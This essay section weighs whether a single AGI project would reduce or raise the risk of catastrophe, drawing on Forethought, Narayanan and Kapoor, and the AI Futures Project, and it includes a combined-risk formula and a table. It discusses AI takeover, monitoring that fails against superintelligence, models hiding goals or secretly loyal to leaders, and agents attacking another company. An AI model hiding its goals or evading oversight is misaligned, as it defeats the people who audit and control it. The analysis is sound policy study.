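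A single project could adopt most of these safeguards, but some would be less effective. If the project gave Congress and the courts their own copies of its best model, the president would not have exclusive access to it. But if the model were secretly loyal to people plotting a coup, every copy would share that loyalty, and Congress might rely on it to judge whether a coup was likely.

The rule against helping with coups also needs protection from the people who wrote it. A project's leaders could train a new version of the AI without the rule, or tell it that an emergency made their orders legal. Security staff would have to be able to refuse their own bosses, which is hard in any organisation and harder in one that has replaced most of its staff with AI.

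### From AGI project to world government

A project might also end up ruling the world without anyone planning a coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen, assuming that people can align AGI. Someone would still have to decide what the AGI should do when its written instructions are unclear, and who may change those instructions. The project's board is the obvious choice to make these decisions.

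If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the board will soon control systems that give it a huge advantage over everyone else. Forethought suggests these systems might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could give some of this power away, for example by publishing the models, but nobody could make it do so.

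How likely a single project is to become a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, whether the project needs outside help to continue, and who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government starts with far more force, can watch what it does and can take it over. A government's project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until they got a copy of the model.

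A coalition of governments would be harder to resist. It would have more armed force and fewer possible enemies, and it might include every country essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill chose four of his nine founding members partly for that reason. Their membership would help keep rivals from starting their own projects, but it would also leave outsiders with almost no way to pressure the coalition.

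Forethought still thinks the danger of an accidental world government is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to one country. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. A government that represents 100 million people represents 100 million times as many as a single ruler who represents only himself, and including the whole world would multiply that number by only another 80. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

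This way of counting makes the exclusion of most of humanity look like a small loss. Billions of people would live under a government they had not chosen, and might not care that it was democratic for its own citizens. Forethought holds these views only weakly and does not claim they settle whether such a project is a good idea.

The coalition's members would have fixed shares of the vote, as in MacAskill's draft treaty. Votes based on population would be dangerous once people could create digital citizens, because a country could seize power by creating more of them than anyone else. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. Forethought also wants the members to agree in advance to renegotiate the whole arrangement after a set number of years. Designing a good world government is very hard, and Forethought expects people to do it much better after more thought and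 with help from AGI and superintelligence.

Countries outside the coalition may not wait that long. If they expect the project to rule them, they have more reason to steal its model, skip precautions in their own projects or bomb its data centres. Forethought therefore wants the project to share major benefits with them and give credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Such assurances are difficult to give because a coalition that can disarm every other country can also break its promises to them. Outsiders would need some protection that still worked after the project had succeeded, such as their own copies of the model.

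### One error, one theft or one bad decision

A project with honest leaders could still use an alignment method with a hidden flaw. If there were several developers, one might be using a different method and notice the problem, or have a sound AI that could help contain the flawed one. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. If OpenAI had been the only developer allowed to build capable AI, Hugging Face would have had to rely on much weaker systems or on one of OpenAI's own models.

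A single project also makes theft less likely but more serious. Supporters of a merger point out that thieves have fewer targets. But if someone steals the project's model, the project is the only organisation that can match the thief, and everyone else depends on it for protection. If there were five developers with similar models and someone stole one, the other four developers would also have AI as good as the thief's.

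A project director who controlled all alignment research could also mistakenly abandon the only method that works. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives a parallel from medicine. For decades, doctors disagreed over whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on the bacterial theory nearly stopped. A few people continued, and in 1984 two of them published decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible. If one director had controlled all ulcer research, that person might have ended work on the bacterial theory in the 1950s.

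Singer and Garzino Demo draw on research into how groups solve problems. Diverse groups search more widely than one expert, and they pursue unpopular ideas for longer. They can also give cautious and adventurous work to different people, which is easier than finding one person who is good at both.

They think AI developers should therefore build communities of different AI systems instead of a single superintelligence. The systems would have different designs and training data, so one could find mistakes another missed. Asking a model to criticise its own answer helps less, because the critic has the same gaps in its training. Many current models contain several "experts" that handle different parts of the work, but developers train those experts together, so they share blind spots too.

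This supports having many kinds of AI more than having many developers, because one project could train a dozen very different models. Several companies may not provide much variety, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers. In addition, Singer and Garzino Demo are writing about scientific discovery, not AI takeover.

Separate organisations have one advantage over separate teams in a single project, whose budgets all ultimately depend on the same leadership. Singer and Garzino Demo warn that a cautious manager at the top of a hierarchy can suppress an unusual idea before anyone has developed it. The project's leaders could promise to protect dissenting teams, but they would be most tempted to break that promise when the government wanted the main system finished and a dissenting team said it was unsafe.

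### Resilience instead of fewer developers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the approach of making AI safer by limiting who can have it. They call such limits "nonproliferation". These limits include export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models, and a single project is the extreme case.

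Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If people rely on keeping powerful AI in a few hands, they lose their main protection as soon as someone leaks a model, an alignment technique fails or an adversary learns to train its own. They also have less reason to build other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that attackers wrote one worm after another for it. If most applications depend on one AI model, attackers can likewise exploit a flaw in that model everywhere. Fewer people would also be able to find the flaw, because only the developer's own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

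Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning able to absorb a shock and keep working. They divide the measures for doing this into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the knowledge and expertise that later defences will need, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts in government.
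- Preparing specific defences, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading AI and its regulation more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They think the first three groups will help however AI develops. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, and that governments can monitor a few developers more easily than many. For now they recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course.

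A single project therefore conflicts mainly with the fourth group. A government could merge all AI developers and still protect whistleblowers, improve hospitals' computer security and fund newspapers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry, in part, that it wouldn't, because politicians who believed they had contained the danger would see little reason to pay for other measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the argument in 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson thought its dangers were unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions on developers now provide a delay of a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely.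 A discovery that made training much cheaper could end even that delay, and the damage would be worse if nobody had used the time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, people improved browsers and operating systems, paid outsiders to report flaws and distributed fixes faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have also been free for years, and defenders now use them routinely. The two propose a similar approach to biological weapons. A terrorist who gets instructions from an AI still needs materials and equipment, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies.

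Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet's success was not painless, since for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This neglect also counts against their own proposal, because a resilience plan doesn't protect anyone unless governments carry it out.

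### When one failure is fatal

Most of these examples concern people who misuse AI. The worms did enormous damage, but the internet survived and engineers learned from each attack. Weakest-link reasoning is instead about a failure that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

In the earlier formula for containment, greater resilience means a higher k, the share of failures that others contain. If k is 90 per cent, the five developers' total risk is only 3.4 per cent, so a merger could prevent little. If k is close to zero, resilience barely reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore depends on k staying high as AI becomes more capable.

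The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves very rapidly by doing its own research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group accepts that monitoring and similar controls can work on AI with roughly human abilities, and that this could gain valuable time, but it expects the same controls to fail against superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project points out that ordinary computer security relies on three facts. People know that their spam filter isn't working against them, most attackers have limited resources, and the police and courts will still exist after the attack. A hostile superintelligence might make all three untrue. The AI Futures Project compares it to a national intelligence agency that wants someone dead, where a good password won't protect the target. Agencies that face such enemies work hard to ensure that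 their own staff are loyal, and the AI Futures Project thinks alignment is the equivalent for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they expect organisations to give an AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. They regard deception as an engineering problem and think developers can test for it with AI's help.

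Other organisations are less patient. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in July 2025. xAI took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project applies the same weakest-link reasoning to the people who use AI, arguing that the most aggressive users will determine how fast it spreads, however careful hospitals and courts are.

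The two sides also disagree about what to do while the danger remains uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. They don't think governments should restrict people's freedom because of a speculative risk. The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020 many people treated a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to worry about, although the virus was already spreading quickly. By the time everyone was certain, it was too late for the most useful precautions.

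That reply supports taking precautions, but it does not show that a single project is one of them. A permanent dictatorship run with superintelligent AI is also a speculative risk, and could be impossible to reverse by the time everyone was certain of the danger.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out points on which members of both camps agree. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed AGI as capable as the best humans within the next decade. Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no AI should control critical systems. They want independent audits and stronger whistleblower protections. They also agree that very rapid AI progress would be dangerous if it happened in secret. A national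 project as secretive as the Manhattan Project could easily create that situation.

### Why several developers may be no protection

Keeping several developers doesn't guarantee that power will stay divided. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, one developer could pull far ahead of the others within months. The world would then have a single project anyway, and it might be run by the company that had taken the fewest precautions.

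Nobody would have designed that project to hold political power. Forethought expects that the chief executive, or the board and largest shareholders, would control a private company's AGI by default. A chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Forethought also expects the government to step in before this happened, but hastily and without involving other countries. If so, the choice is whether to plan a single project in advance or improvise one.

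Having several AI developers offers little protection against a coup if they cooperate in it or all obey the same president. The American developers are all subject to the same government, which in 2026 was already deciding who could use some of their new models.

Supporters of a single project can add that it would be easier to audit. Inspectors would have one group of data centres to watch, one set of training records to read and one staff to interview, and they could be there from the first day. At present, outsiders mostly have to rely on what each company chooses to publish.

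Spreading control among more people has drawbacks too. Clifton and colleagues favour decentralised AI, and a company that uses blockchains to share decisions among many voters supported their work. Even so, they point out that if voters must decide whether to pursue a technique that might lead to AGI, each voter needs to know about the technique and any of them could leak it. They add that large groups often fail to agree on known solutions, as with climate change.

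An audit is only useful if the auditors understand the AI and can act on what they find. With several developers, a government can hire experts from one company to examine another's model. With a single project, most people with the relevant expertise will either work there or have left long enough ago that their knowledge is out of date. If the government also owns the project, it will be auditing itself. MacAskill's plan partly avoids this, because several countries would share control of the project.

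### Comparing the combined risks

The earlier test for a single project compared its risk of causing an AI catastrophe with the combined risk from all the developers it replaced. A fuller test also has to include the risk that people use AI to seize power. Let t be the chance of a takeover by AI, and let s be the chance that a small group seizes power if AI does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the combined risk is

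1 − (1 − t)(1 − s)

In the five-developer example, t is 30.7 per cent when failures are independent. Adding a seizure risk of 5 per cent brings the combined risk to 34.1 per cent. A single project with a takeover risk of 10 per cent has a lower combined risk only if its seizure risk is below 26.8 per cent. If its takeover risk is 20 per cent, its seizure risk must be below 17.7 per cent.

The limits are much lower if people could make the five developers safer without merging them. The table shows two such cases, again with a seizure risk of 5 per cent. The last two columns give the highest seizure risk at which a single project would still be as good as five separate developers.

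| Alternative to a single project | Takeover risk | Combined risk | Limit if the project's takeover risk is 10% | Limit if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers as they are | 30.7% | 34.1% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| The worst developer meets a minimum standard | 17.7% | 21.8% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Others contain half of all failures | 16.1% | 20.3% | 11.5% | 0.4% |

A project with a 20 per cent takeover risk is therefore a poor choice if either improvement is possible, even if its leaders would almost certainly not abuse their power.

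All these inputs are illustrative, and the disagreement over a single project is largely about their size. Davidson and Hadshar, whose best guess was that a merger would be bad overall, put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent. If the takeover risk with several developers is 10 per cent and the seizure risk is 5 per cent, a single project that could never lose control of its AI would still be worse than several developers if its seizure risk were above 14.5 per cent. Someone who keeps the 5 per cent seizure risk for several developers, but puts the takeover risk at 95 per cent with several developers and 50 per cent with one project, would accept a seizure risk of up to 90.5 per cent from the single project.

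People also disagree about the seizure risk with several developers. If it were 15 per cent instead of 5, perhaps because one company was likely to pull ahead, a single project with a 10 per cent takeover risk could have a seizure risk of up to 34.5 per cent and still be better than the five developers as they are.

The first limit in the table also depends on the assumption that a seizure of power would be as bad as an AI takeover. People would survive most dictatorships and might eventually overthrow them, although an AI army could make overthrowing them impossible. If a seizure of power is only half as bad, the limit rises from 26.8 to 49.8 per cent. It falls for anyone who thinks that some dictatorships would be worse than extinction.

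Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers on these risks at all. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules, but we have neither a record nor a precise model of AI catastrophes. Forecasters' estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. A difference of a few points between two combined risks is therefore a poor reason to choose one policy over another. The formula is more useful for working out what someone has to believe to favour a single project.

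The two risks are also connected. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who tried to seize power with AI would make an AI takeover much easier, because they would have to trust the AI with weapons and authority and could not easily use other people to control it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone at the project attempts a coup, half of all attempts succeed, and a quarter of the failed attempts end with a misaligned AI in control. The total risk from coup attempts is then 12.5 per cent, with 10 per cent from successful coups and 2.5 per cent from AI takeovers.

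Some precautions would reduce both risks. A model that is secretly loyal to a chief executive looks much like a model that is hiding its own goals, because both behave well until they have a chance to act. Auditors who learned to detect one would probably get better at detecting the other, but the chief executive would have to give them access to the models.
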